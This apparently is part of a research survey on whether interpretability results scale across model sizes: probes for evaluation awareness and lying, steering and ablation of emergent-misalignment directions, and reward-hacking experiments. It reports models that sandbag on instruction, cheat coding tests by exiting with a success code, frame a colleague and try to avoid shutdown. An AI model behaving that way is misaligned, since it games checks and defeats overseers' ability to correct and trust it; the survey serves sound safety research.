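Leaving out Qwen2.5 probably matters more than any other choice, because it is the only family that both studies tested. Their results for Qwen2.5 agree, but the studies differ on whether those results should count. In an appendix, Chaudhary and colleagues say that the Qwen models do not show the expected increase with size. Both studies also found the best layer of Qwen2.5-32B at the very start of the network.

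Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the family because its pattern was anomalous and earlier work had found that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. That earlier work concerned mathematics benchmarks. Manek checked the SAD prompts themselves in two ways:

- **Completion.** Each model received the first 60% of 50 prompts and had to continue them. The overlap with the real endings was low everywhere, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and no higher for Qwen than for the other families.
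- **Familiarity.** A model that had memorised the prompts should find them unusually predictable. Every model instead found them less predictable than comparable prompts from the same dataset. The ratio of the two perplexities ranged from 1.18 to 6.31, where a figure below 1 would suggest memorisation.

These checks make verbatim memorisation unlikely, though the evidence is weakest for Qwen2.5-32B, which had the lowest ratio. They cannot detect general exposure to writing about AI tests. Still, they leave little reason to drop the Qwen2.5 family, and dropping it after seeing that it contradicts the trend weakens the case for a general law. Fitting the power law to Manek's figures gives an exponent b of about −0.01 for Qwen2.5 and −0.41 for Gemma 2, so neither family supports growth with model size.

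The two studies also treat AUROCs below 0.5 differently. Chaudhary uses the distance from 0.5, while Manek uses the signed maximum. If one layer has an AUROC of 0.25 and another 0.70, Chaudhary's measure favours the first (0.25 against 0.20) and Manek's favours the second. Distance is a fair measure of whether the two kinds of prompt can be separated, but it ignores the direction of the separation. The probe direction points from deployment towards evaluation, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.25 tends to score deployment prompts above evaluation prompts, which is the wrong way round.

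Manek's signed scores have a similar problem. The direction points towards evaluation, but the AUROC counts deployment as the positive class. Taken literally, a score above 0.5 means that deployment prompts looked more like evaluation than the test prompts did. A layer that worked as intended would score below 0.5, so selecting the layer with the highest score would miss it. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from answer letters but the scores are averages over whole prompts. That caution is reasonable, but it also means that the term "evaluation awareness" overstates what the scores measure.

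A third study suggests that both general claims are too simple. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran the same kind of probe on a subset of the SAD prompts. In the instruct versions of Gemma 3, the best AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, as Chaudhary's law predicts. In the base versions, it rose from 0.761 at 1B to 0.773 at 4B, then fell to 0.696 at 12B. Qwen3 shows no clear trend from 0.6B to 14B.

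The probe may also miss much of what a model represents. Nayan's team also fitted a logistic regression to SAD prompts, and for Gemma 2 9B-Instruct it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.707 for the difference-of-means probe. A trend in the difference-of-means score therefore reflects how well a direction from 203 artificial pairs transfers to SAD at each size, not how much information about being tested each model represents.

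### Whether the signal moves to earlier layers

Manek considers the shift in depth the more important finding. The shift may occur because small models rely on surface cues that become separable only after much processing, while large models represent the context earlier and more abstractly.

Small differences in score can change which layer is best, though, because many layers can have nearly equal scores. Nayan's team ran each Qwen3 model with its thinking mode (in which it reasons before answering) off and on. The weights are the same in both settings.

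| Qwen3 model | Best AUROC, thinking off | Best layer | Best AUROC, thinking on | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.718 | 14 | 0.734 | 14 |
| 1.7B | 0.750 | 10 | 0.700 | 2 |
| 4B | 0.748 | 4 | 0.729 | 5 |
| 8B | 0.727 | 20 | 0.778 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.684 | 33 | 0.696 | 6 |

At 14B, changing the setting moved the best layer from late to early but changed the AUROC by 0.012. With thinking off, the larger models peak later than the 4B model, which is the opposite of Manek's pattern.

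The best layer also depends on the test prompts. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, it was layer 16 on SAD and layer 47 on a second dataset. Teams also disagree about Gemma 2. Manek found the 9B model's best layer almost at the end, while Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 in both the base and instruct versions. The two teams agree closely on Llama 3.2, with a peak of about 0.87 at layer 6 for the 1B model and 0.69 at layer 12 for the 3B model, so the method can give repeatable results.

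The early peaks in Qwen2.5 have a simpler explanation than abstract awareness. The 14B model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek recorded the residual stream at the input to each layer. The input to layer 1 is the embedding of each token, before the model has combined any information across tokens, so the vector for an answer depends only on its letter. If all the answers are A or B, the probe direction can only be the difference between the embeddings of those two letters, and averaging the projections over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count.

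If the layer numbering is as Manek describes, the 14B model's AUROC of 0.754 reflects only the vocabulary of the test prompts, not anything the model computed from them. The 32B model's probe does best at the second of 64 layers, after only one layer of processing. Surface cues are the most likely source of both peaks. This vocabulary signal may exist at every size, with the late-layer probe outperforming it in the 1.5B and 3B models but not in the larger ones. Reporting every model's layer 1 AUROC as a baseline would test this.

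Formatting is the most obvious surface cue. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user chats, then rewrote the chats in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewritten chats as evaluation, but none of the conversational test prompts. A second probe, trained on data in which both contexts appeared in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chats and correctly labelled all the conversational test prompts as evaluation.

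Devbunova's first probe was trained on benchmark questions, which neither Chaudhary nor Manek used for training, so its failure doesn't directly apply to their probes. In the ten Gemma models that Nayan's team tested on Devbunova's data, the difference-of-means probe still scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Some signal remains after controlling for format, but nobody has shown how it changes across a full range of model sizes in one family.

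### What models say when asked

Manek's last column gives little evidence that models with a stronger internal signal are better at recognising tests, which would have made the probe results more convincing. With 400 prompts, accuracy between about 45% and 55% is compatible with guessing. The Qwen2.5 models with the highest AUROCs (1.5B and 3B) scored at chance, while the 7B model, which had the lowest, was right 59% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe signal of all and also scored at chance, though it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

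In Manek's test, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% at 2B to 50.7% at 27B. But when Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to classify 500 chat transcripts, Gemma 2 27B-Instruct was among the best, with an AUROC of 0.693 compared with 0.676 for the 9B version. Across all their models, this behavioural score rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, as much as one or two tenfold increases in size. The behavioural score had almost no correlation with the probe score (−0.11).

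A probe's results and a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested can also differ on individual prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared them in six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3 at two sizes each. The probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six, yet the models rarely mentioned a test, even on prompts from an honesty benchmark that might invite it. Remarks that at least weakly suggested awareness of a test appeared in 5.4% of answers from Qwen3-8B, 5.3% from Qwen3-32B, 3.2% from Olmo 3 7B and 6.1% from Olmo 3 32B.

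Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's rating of these remarks stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction. A strong correlation would have been hard to find because so few answers contained any such remarks, but the result does not support using the probe to predict what a model will say.

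### Deception probes

Probes for deception show a clearer improvement with size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 instruct models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, along with 1.5B and 7B reasoning models that DeepSeek made from the same family. They reduced multiple-choice questions from MMLU to two options, told the model to argue persuasively for one, and counted arguments for the wrong option as deceptive. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the residual stream at the last token.

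Probe accuracy was no better than guessing at 1.5B. It reached 70–80% in the models from 7B upwards and more than 90% in the 7B reasoning variant. In each model where the probe beat chance, accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through, and then declined slightly. This is at least what one would expect if the signal depends on processing rather than vocabulary.

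The size trend may arise partly because smaller models know less. A model that doesn't know the right answer cannot represent its argument as false, so the probe has nothing to detect when the 1.5B model fails the question. Poor instruction-following probably contributes less. An evaluator classed 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% at 14B. If those figures refer to the arguments for wrong options, a perfect detector would reach about 83% at 1.5B even without the filtering that Boxo and colleagues applied. They acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on instruction may not be true deception.

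They also counted how many separate directions carry the signal. They trained a probe to find a direction, removed that direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in Qwen2.5-14B and the 7B reasoning model. Larger models have wider residual streams, which leave more room for redundant copies. But width alone doesn't explain the increase, because the 14B model has 2.5 times as many dimensions as the 3B model and about five times as many usable directions.

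Newer studies offer limited evidence that lie detection improves with scale. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models from 2B to 1,000B parameters. To avoid mistaking ignorance for lying, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. When they prompted models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These correlations pool many model families and use a capability score, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

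The detectors did much worse on 27B models that the team had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. For the probes and the detector based on output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 (0.5 is chance). A trend measured on prompted lies may therefore be weak evidence about lies a model has learned in training.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four types of probe on about 153,000 transcripts to detect agents secretly pursuing a second task. Every probe scored far lower on the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models than on the larger ones, where the four types mostly performed about equally well. Performance therefore seems to jump after the smallest models rather than rise steadily with size. Small models were also more sensitive to wording. Changing the follow-up question put to the agent moved a probe's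 AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by no more than 0.06 from 9B upwards, so a sweep that uses only one question could give a badly misleading result for its smallest model.

Training probes on better data also helped them detect lies that models had been trained to tell. The most flexible probe reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. Seven of the eight came from Cooney's team. Some earlier probes therefore failed even though the models contained the information they needed.

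### Signals that the model may not use

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the signal the probe detects. Larger models have many deception directions, and if nearly 100 of them each allow a classifier to beat chance, the model may not rely on the one the first probe finds. Removing that direction may therefore change nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a probe direction for evaluation awareness affects how a model underperforms on purpose. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe direction to the residual stream recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it was in deployment recovered 83%. They suspect that the model does not use its representation of evaluation awareness when it hides what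 it knows.

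## Intervention studies: do misalignment directions keep their causal role

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations along that direction and observing its behaviour. They have run such tests on emergent misalignment in open models of 4B to 32B parameters and in GPT-4o. Adding a misalignment direction often makes a model misbehave, and removing it often reduces misbehaviour. But the teams extracted their directions in different ways, from models trained on different data, and few ran the same test at more than one model size.

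### Extracting, adding and removing a direction

Most teams start with a fine-tuned model that gives both misaligned and aligned answers. They record the residual stream h at one layer for each answer, average over its tokens, and subtract the mean for the aligned answers from the mean for the misaligned ones:

d = mean(h | misaligned answers) − mean(h | aligned answers)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the component along v. Both tests need a control, usually the same intervention with a random direction, because a large enough change to h in any direction can change a model's answers.

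### One direction for several datasets

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the claim that different harmful datasets produce one shared direction. According to Li and colleagues, it found that directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.01. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Soligo's team took a direction from a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter, used it to steer the original model, and ablated it from that copy and two others.

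High cosines can overstate how much two directions share. Activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and those few can dominate any difference of means. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this in Qwen2.5-32B by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The cosine between their directions for risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Ablating one model's direction from another model is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the cosine alone.

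### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for similar directions in GPT-4o, which is probably much larger than any of the open models in these experiments. Instead of subtracting means, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction and often corresponds to a recognisable topic or style. The search had five steps:

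1. Fine-tune GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code, and measure how much each of 2.1 million latents changes on 44 test prompts.
2. Rank the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models, and take 1,000 candidates.
3. Add each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten latents that produce the most misalignment, and check that subtracting them reduces it in the fine-tuned models.
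5. Read the texts that activate each latent most strongly, to interpret it.

The latent ranked tenth in step 2 had the strongest effect, and the team named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

This shows that a much larger model has directions with a causal role, but not that they are the same directions as in Qwen2.5-14B. The ten latents also raise the possibility that a single difference-of-means direction mixes several features. To find out, researchers would need to use both methods in the same model.

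*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the OpenAI approach to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same 10% limit on incoherence. The three models are close in size but come from different families, so the paper compares families rather than sizes. The main steering layer also varies, from layer 11 of 32 in Llama to layer 15 of 28 in Qwen.

### Interventions in Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B

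*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf) extracted a misalignment structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected which speaker the prompt described. The paper kept several directions for each topic instead of one, and the directions for four unrelated topics largely overlapped.

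Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the narrow task, so the intervention may have blocked all learning from the harmful data, rather than only stopping what the model learned from spreading to other topics.

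Drake and Eberstadt tested a single direction at 32B. They took it from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to a second 32B model that shared only its pretraining with the first, which they call a transplant. Any effect could not then come from the second model's own harmful training, because it had none. The main run collected 2,000 answers per condition:

| Receiving model | Misalignment direction added | Random direction added | Nothing added |
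|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.55% | 0.90% | 0.55% |
| Instruct model fine-tuned on secure code | 3.35% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The transplant has a real but small effect. In repeats with three other training seeds, it produced 2.83% misaligned answers on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth seed yielded only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. On 20 questions not used to extract the direction, the rates were 6.3% with the direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with nothing added.

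The effect also depends on the receiving model. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to the original instruct model, none of its 800 answers was misaligned. A second direction, which they built by contrasting "evil" and "ethical" system prompts, produced 11.5% misaligned answers in the same model at the same strength. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.35 to 0.55, so two reasonable extraction methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model responds to "the" misalignment direction. Soligo's team had successfully steered the 14B instruct model with a direction from its fine-tuned copy. Model size, training data, or adapter rank might explain why this failed at 32B.

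To test removal, Drake and Eberstadt used a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which had more misalignment to remove. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers by roughly half, from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%, and ablating the insecure-code direction did not lower it either. Ablating the model's own direction in every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

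### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The same study compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. After training on insecure code, the instruct model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time with rank-32 LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning, averaged over four seeds. Activations moved towards the misalignment direction under LoRA (cosine 0.11) and away from it under full fine-tuning (−0.10). On a separate set of answers, both methods moved activations away from the direction, but full fine-tuning moved them further.

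Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter (LoRA) has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing persona that happens to help with the task. Full fine-tuning can learn that skill separately. Bad medical advice is closer to general misbehaviour than insecure coding is, so the choice of fine-tuning method should matter less. The rates fit this prediction, at 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning.

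Adapter rank also changes the apparent effect of size. At 32B, misalignment from insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. At 7B and 14B, it stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A sweep would therefore show a sharp rise between 14B and 32B at rank 1 but almost none at rank 64. These runs used one seed and one learning rate. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter at 32B learned nothing.

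An internal measurement also suggests a difference between sizes. Drake and Eberstadt pushed the untrained model along the misalignment direction and measured how its loss on the insecure-code examples changed. At 32B the loss fell (a slope of −0.52), so strengthening the direction would help the model fit the data. At 7B the slope was close to zero (0.024). The units differ between the two models, so the ratio of the slopes is meaningless, but the result is consistent with the absence of misalignment at 7B.

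### Directions that do not transfer

Li and colleagues challenge the idea of one shared direction by comparing advice with code. These are average cosines across layers:

| Model | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
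| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row is especially informative because the harmful content is the same and only the format differs.

Another experiment tested whether the insecure-code direction had any causal role in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. That model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

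A short calculation shows why this is surprising. Let v be the medical direction and u the insecure-code direction, both of length one. Removing u changes the component along v from v·h to

v·h − (u·h)(v·u)

With v·u = −0.04, the change is only 4% of the component along u. Unless that component is very large, the ablation barely changes the component along the medical direction, so the extra misalignment must come from something else. The insecure-code direction may carry information that normally helps keep answers aligned, or this layer may be sensitive to any ablation. Li and colleagues report no control that ablates a random direction, which would distinguish these two explanations.

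In Li and colleagues' alternative account, which is based on distance, fine-tuned models give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data (mean rank correlation −0.73). The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern does not arise simply because questions near the training data tend to elicit harmful answers. Distance predicts the response to a single question less well than −0.73 suggests, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result.

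They also use distance to argue against the idea that a model adopts a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation almost vanished (−0.08). When they gave models examples of evil answers, it became positive (0.43). If fine-tuning had the same effect as such prompts, harmfulness should not depend so strongly on distance.

Distance hardly predicted how harmfulness changed when the team added random tokens to the end of a question (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12 in three models). Projection onto a misalignment direction predicted these changes better in two of the three models (0.34 and 0.69) but failed in the third.

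The two accounts are partly compatible. A fine-tuned model could produce harmful answers through the same direction on every question but use it more strongly on questions near its training data, which would explain why distance predicts which questions draw harmful answers. However, the Olmo results contradict the stronger claim that all harmful datasets lead to the same direction.

### Steering at several sizes

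In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared steering across three sizes of Qwen3.5. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with the same LoRA settings, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding prompts. They used the average difference between the two versions' activations as the steering direction, which includes everything the fine-tuning changed, whether or not it relates to misalignment. They added this direction to the original model while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

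The strength was α = 3 at every size, applied to the raw difference without scaling it to length one. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a coherent, harmful answer.

| Model | Steered layers | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11–13 of 32 | 11.50% | 18.21% | 21.67% | 27.00% |
| 9B | 11–12 of 32 | 13.42% | 19.81% | 26.33% | 39.67% |
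| 27B | 22–25 of 64 | 19.81% | 23.32% | 28.67% | 35.33% |

The original models scored between 0 and 0.33%, so steering worked at every size. It also caused harmful answers more often than the fine-tuning that produced the direction. According to Cao and colleagues, larger models tend to respond more strongly overall.

The evidence for that tendency is weak. On StrongREJECT, the difference between 4B and 27B is 5.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could be chance. The clearest difference is on HEx-PHI, where the 9B model has the highest rate, 12.7 points above the 4B model with a standard error of 3.8.

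The choice of layers affects the result far more than model size does. In the 27B model, steering layers 21–24 gave a StrongREJECT rate of 14.38%, layers 22–25 gave 33.55%, and layers 24–25 gave 0.32%. The main results report 23.32% for layers 22–25, although the settings appear to be identical, and this ten-point gap is twice the difference between the 4B and 27B models.

The same α may also steer the models by different amounts, because the length of the raw difference depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model, and the team steered three, two and four layers at the three sizes. In a separate test at 27B on layers 0–15, the rate was 8.63% at α = 2, 37.38% at 2.5 and 12.78% at 3, where most answers had become incoherent. If the rate peaks at a different α in each model, a comparison at a single α could show almost any trend.

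As a useful control, Cao and colleagues steered the 27B model with a direction from fine-tuning on secure code. It produced no harmful answers at the same α, although they did not match its length to that of the insecure-code direction. They do not report this control for the 4B or 9B models, and they report no tests with a random direction or ablation. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure the loss of refusals more than misbehaviour on unrelated questions.

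Drake and Eberstadt compare two sizes with better controls, but they intervene during training. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on bad medical advice while subtracting the misalignment direction from the residual stream, then tested the models without the subtraction. The figures are rates of misaligned answers averaged over three seeds, or ranges where no average is available.

| Vector subtracted during training | 7B | 32B |
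|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Misalignment direction | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Random direction | 15.5–19.4% | 12.0% |

Subtracting the direction made both models more misaligned, while subtracting a random vector of the same length did not. Drake and Eberstadt think the model compensates during training by moving further along the direction. The effect was smaller at 32B (9 points) than at 7B (26 points), but the size of the subtracted vector relative to each model's activations may have differed.

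They conclude that removing the direction during training is counterproductive for openly harmful data, whereas with insecure code it reduced misaligned answers from about 5% to about 1%. But the two experiments differed in operation as well as data. They ablated the direction for insecure code but subtracted a fixed vector for medical advice. A model can cancel the subtraction by learning to add the vector back, and it will keep adding it after the subtraction stops. Ablation makes this harder because it removes whatever the model adds along the direction in the ablated layers. Running both operations on both datasets would show whether the data or the operation explains the difference.

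### Three kinds of stability

Claims that a misalignment direction is "shared" or "convergent" can mean across datasets, training methods or model sizes, and some of these claims have much more evidence than others.

| What changes | What researchers have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Directions from advice datasets are similar, at least before whitening. The insecure-code direction does not remove misalignment caused by medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt, Li and colleagues). | The same comparison at several sizes |
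| Training method | In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA and full fine-tuning differ on insecure code but not on medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt). | Other model families |
| Model size | Adding a direction works in Qwen3.5 from 4B to 27B (Cao and colleagues). Subtracting one during training raises misalignment at 7B and 32B (Drake and Eberstadt). | Ablation and a random control at every size |

Soligo's experiment at 14B, Drake and Eberstadt's at 32B and OpenAI's on GPT-4o each differ from the others in at least two of these conditions. Similar results under such different conditions are encouraging, but we cannot attribute a difference in results to model size.

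### The missing experiment

None of these studies extracts a direction, ablates it and runs a random control at every size of one family under one training recipe. Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 32B would suit such an experiment, with bad medical advice as the training data, because harmful advice causes misalignment even in small models. With harmful and harmless versions of the data and three seeds, six sizes need 36 fine-tuned models. The steps at each size would be:

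1. **Extract.** Compute the direction from equal numbers of misaligned and aligned answers, and use different questions for the later tests.
2. **Choose layers by a fixed rule.** Select them on validation questions, and publish the results for every layer, since the best relative depth may change with size.
3. **Add.** Set the strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at that layer, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-4o. Test several strengths and report the highest misalignment rate with no more than 10% incoherent answers.
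4. **Ablate.** Remove the direction from the misaligned model and measure how much misalignment remains.
5. **Repeat with controls.** Use random directions and the direction from the harmless fine-tuning, at matched strength.

The random control for ablation needs particular care. A random direction in d dimensions contains on average 1/d of a vector's squared length, which is 0.11% at 0.5B (d = 896) and 0.02% at 32B (d = 5,120). Removing it changes almost nothing, and even less in larger models. A fairer control moves each activation as far as the real ablation does, but in a random direction r of length one:

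h′ = h − (v·h)r

The main result would be the share of misalignment that depends on the direction:

share = (rate with random control − rate with real ablation) / rate with random control

By Drake and Eberstadt's figures for Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the direction cuts the misalignment rate by (22 − 9.8) / 22, or about 55%. If the cut were close to 55% at every size, the direction would have kept its causal role even if the misalignment rate before ablation rose or fell. If the cut shrank as models grew, the behaviour might depend on more directions in larger models. Ablating several directions at once would test this.

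Small models may need many more answers if they are misaligned less often. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% takes about 200 answers per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A drop from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300, and more if answers to the same question tend to agree. Training the models to similar rates of misalignment first would reduce the number of answers needed, but the training recipe would then differ between sizes.

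## Tests on frontier models of what smaller open models suggested

Even a complete Qwen2.5 experiment would stop at 32B, or at 72B if the team had enough hardware. Finding out whether a small-model result holds in a frontier model requires testing it there. Few such tests exist, and some results that look like them started with frontier models and moved to smaller ones.

### Two directions of replication

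Betley and colleagues first found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a frontier model of its day. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced it in open models as small as 0.5B parameters. This shows that small models can display a behaviour already known in a large one, but not that a new finding in a small model will hold in a large one. Researchers who already know which behaviour they are looking for can also keep changing the training data until a small model shows it.

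Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 misaligned behaviours, 20 occur in both small and large models, 5 only in large ones, 60 only in small ones and 15 in neither. Then 20 of the 25 behaviours in large models (80%) also appear in small ones, but only 20 of the 80 behaviours in small models (25%) appear in large ones. Small models can therefore be poor predictors of large ones even if many behaviours found in large models have been replicated in small ones.

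To test a sweep, researchers have to state a prediction based on the smaller models before they test the larger ones, because published sweeps disagree so much that almost any frontier result would match one of them.

The most common prediction, that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment, is also rather vague. Qureshi (2026) states it in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI. It gives a direction but no size, so a frontier model one percentage point worse than a small model would confirm it just as well as one 40 points worse.

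### From harmless reward hacks to production training

Reward hacking comes closest to being a small-model result that was later tested at the frontier. In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on more than a thousand examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Although this cheating was harmless in itself, the models went on to cheat in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as fantasising about a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down.

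The study found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. Two sizes cannot establish a trend, and these two models also differ in post-training.

These results suggest that a model that learns to cheat during its ordinary training will start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

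This supports a link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour under more realistic training, but it is weaker evidence about size. The broadest misbehaviour in *School of Reward Hacks* came from GPT-4.1, already a frontier model, so the prediction did not really start from small models. The training method also changed from imitation to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.

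### Attempts to repeat the result in open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment using the open models Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). The models solved programming problems in an environment that allowed three cheats, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran.

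Following Anthropic's design, the team introduced the cheats in two ways. In the prompted setting, they described the cheats in the system prompt and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers about the cheats, and did not mention the cheats in the prompt.

All four models learned to cheat in the prompted setting. After training on documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. The table gives the Olmo results from runs without a KL penalty, averaged where there were two random seeds. The overall score combines four tests, including one for whether the model will frame a colleague.

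| Setting | Overall score, 7B | Overall score, 32B | Average without the colleague test, 7B | Average without the colleague test, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 4.0% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Documents | 11.4% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Both combined | 12.5% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The larger model is more misaligned in the prompted setting and less misaligned in the other two. Almost all of that reversal comes from the colleague test, on which the 7B model averaged 52% after training on documents and the 32B model 20%. Without it, the two sizes are level in both settings that used documents. (The overall scores equal the sum of the four test rates divided by six, as if two tests that the team dropped still counted as zeros. This lowers every overall score by a third, so it does not affect the comparison between sizes.)

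The choice of baseline matters too. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same environments with the cheats disabled. In the document setting, the 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The 7B model had higher misalignment scores, but the evidence was less clear because its control had also drifted towards misalignment.

In both families, training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in the larger model (Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B) but not in the smaller one (Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS-20B). A forecast based on these four models would have predicted at least as strong an effect in a frontier model. That forecast would have been wrong for Anthropic's model, in which MacDiarmid's team had found no such rise, though the two experiments differ in training and scoring, so this is not a clean refutation.

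GPT-OSS-120B is also the clearest failure at a particular size. Its misalignment hardly rose in the prompted setting and fell significantly when the team combined the two settings. Its earlier training may explain this better than its size, since OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models in the document setting had no post-training.

Larger open models do not necessarily show the effect. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, were trained with reinforcement learning on a more varied set of coding tasks, without synthetic documents. Both learned to reward hack frequently but showed almost no wider misalignment. Both did become broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, so the training method seems to matter more here than scale.

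The model family matters as well. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models generalized cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. A sweep confined to Qwen3 might therefore underestimate cheating in other families.

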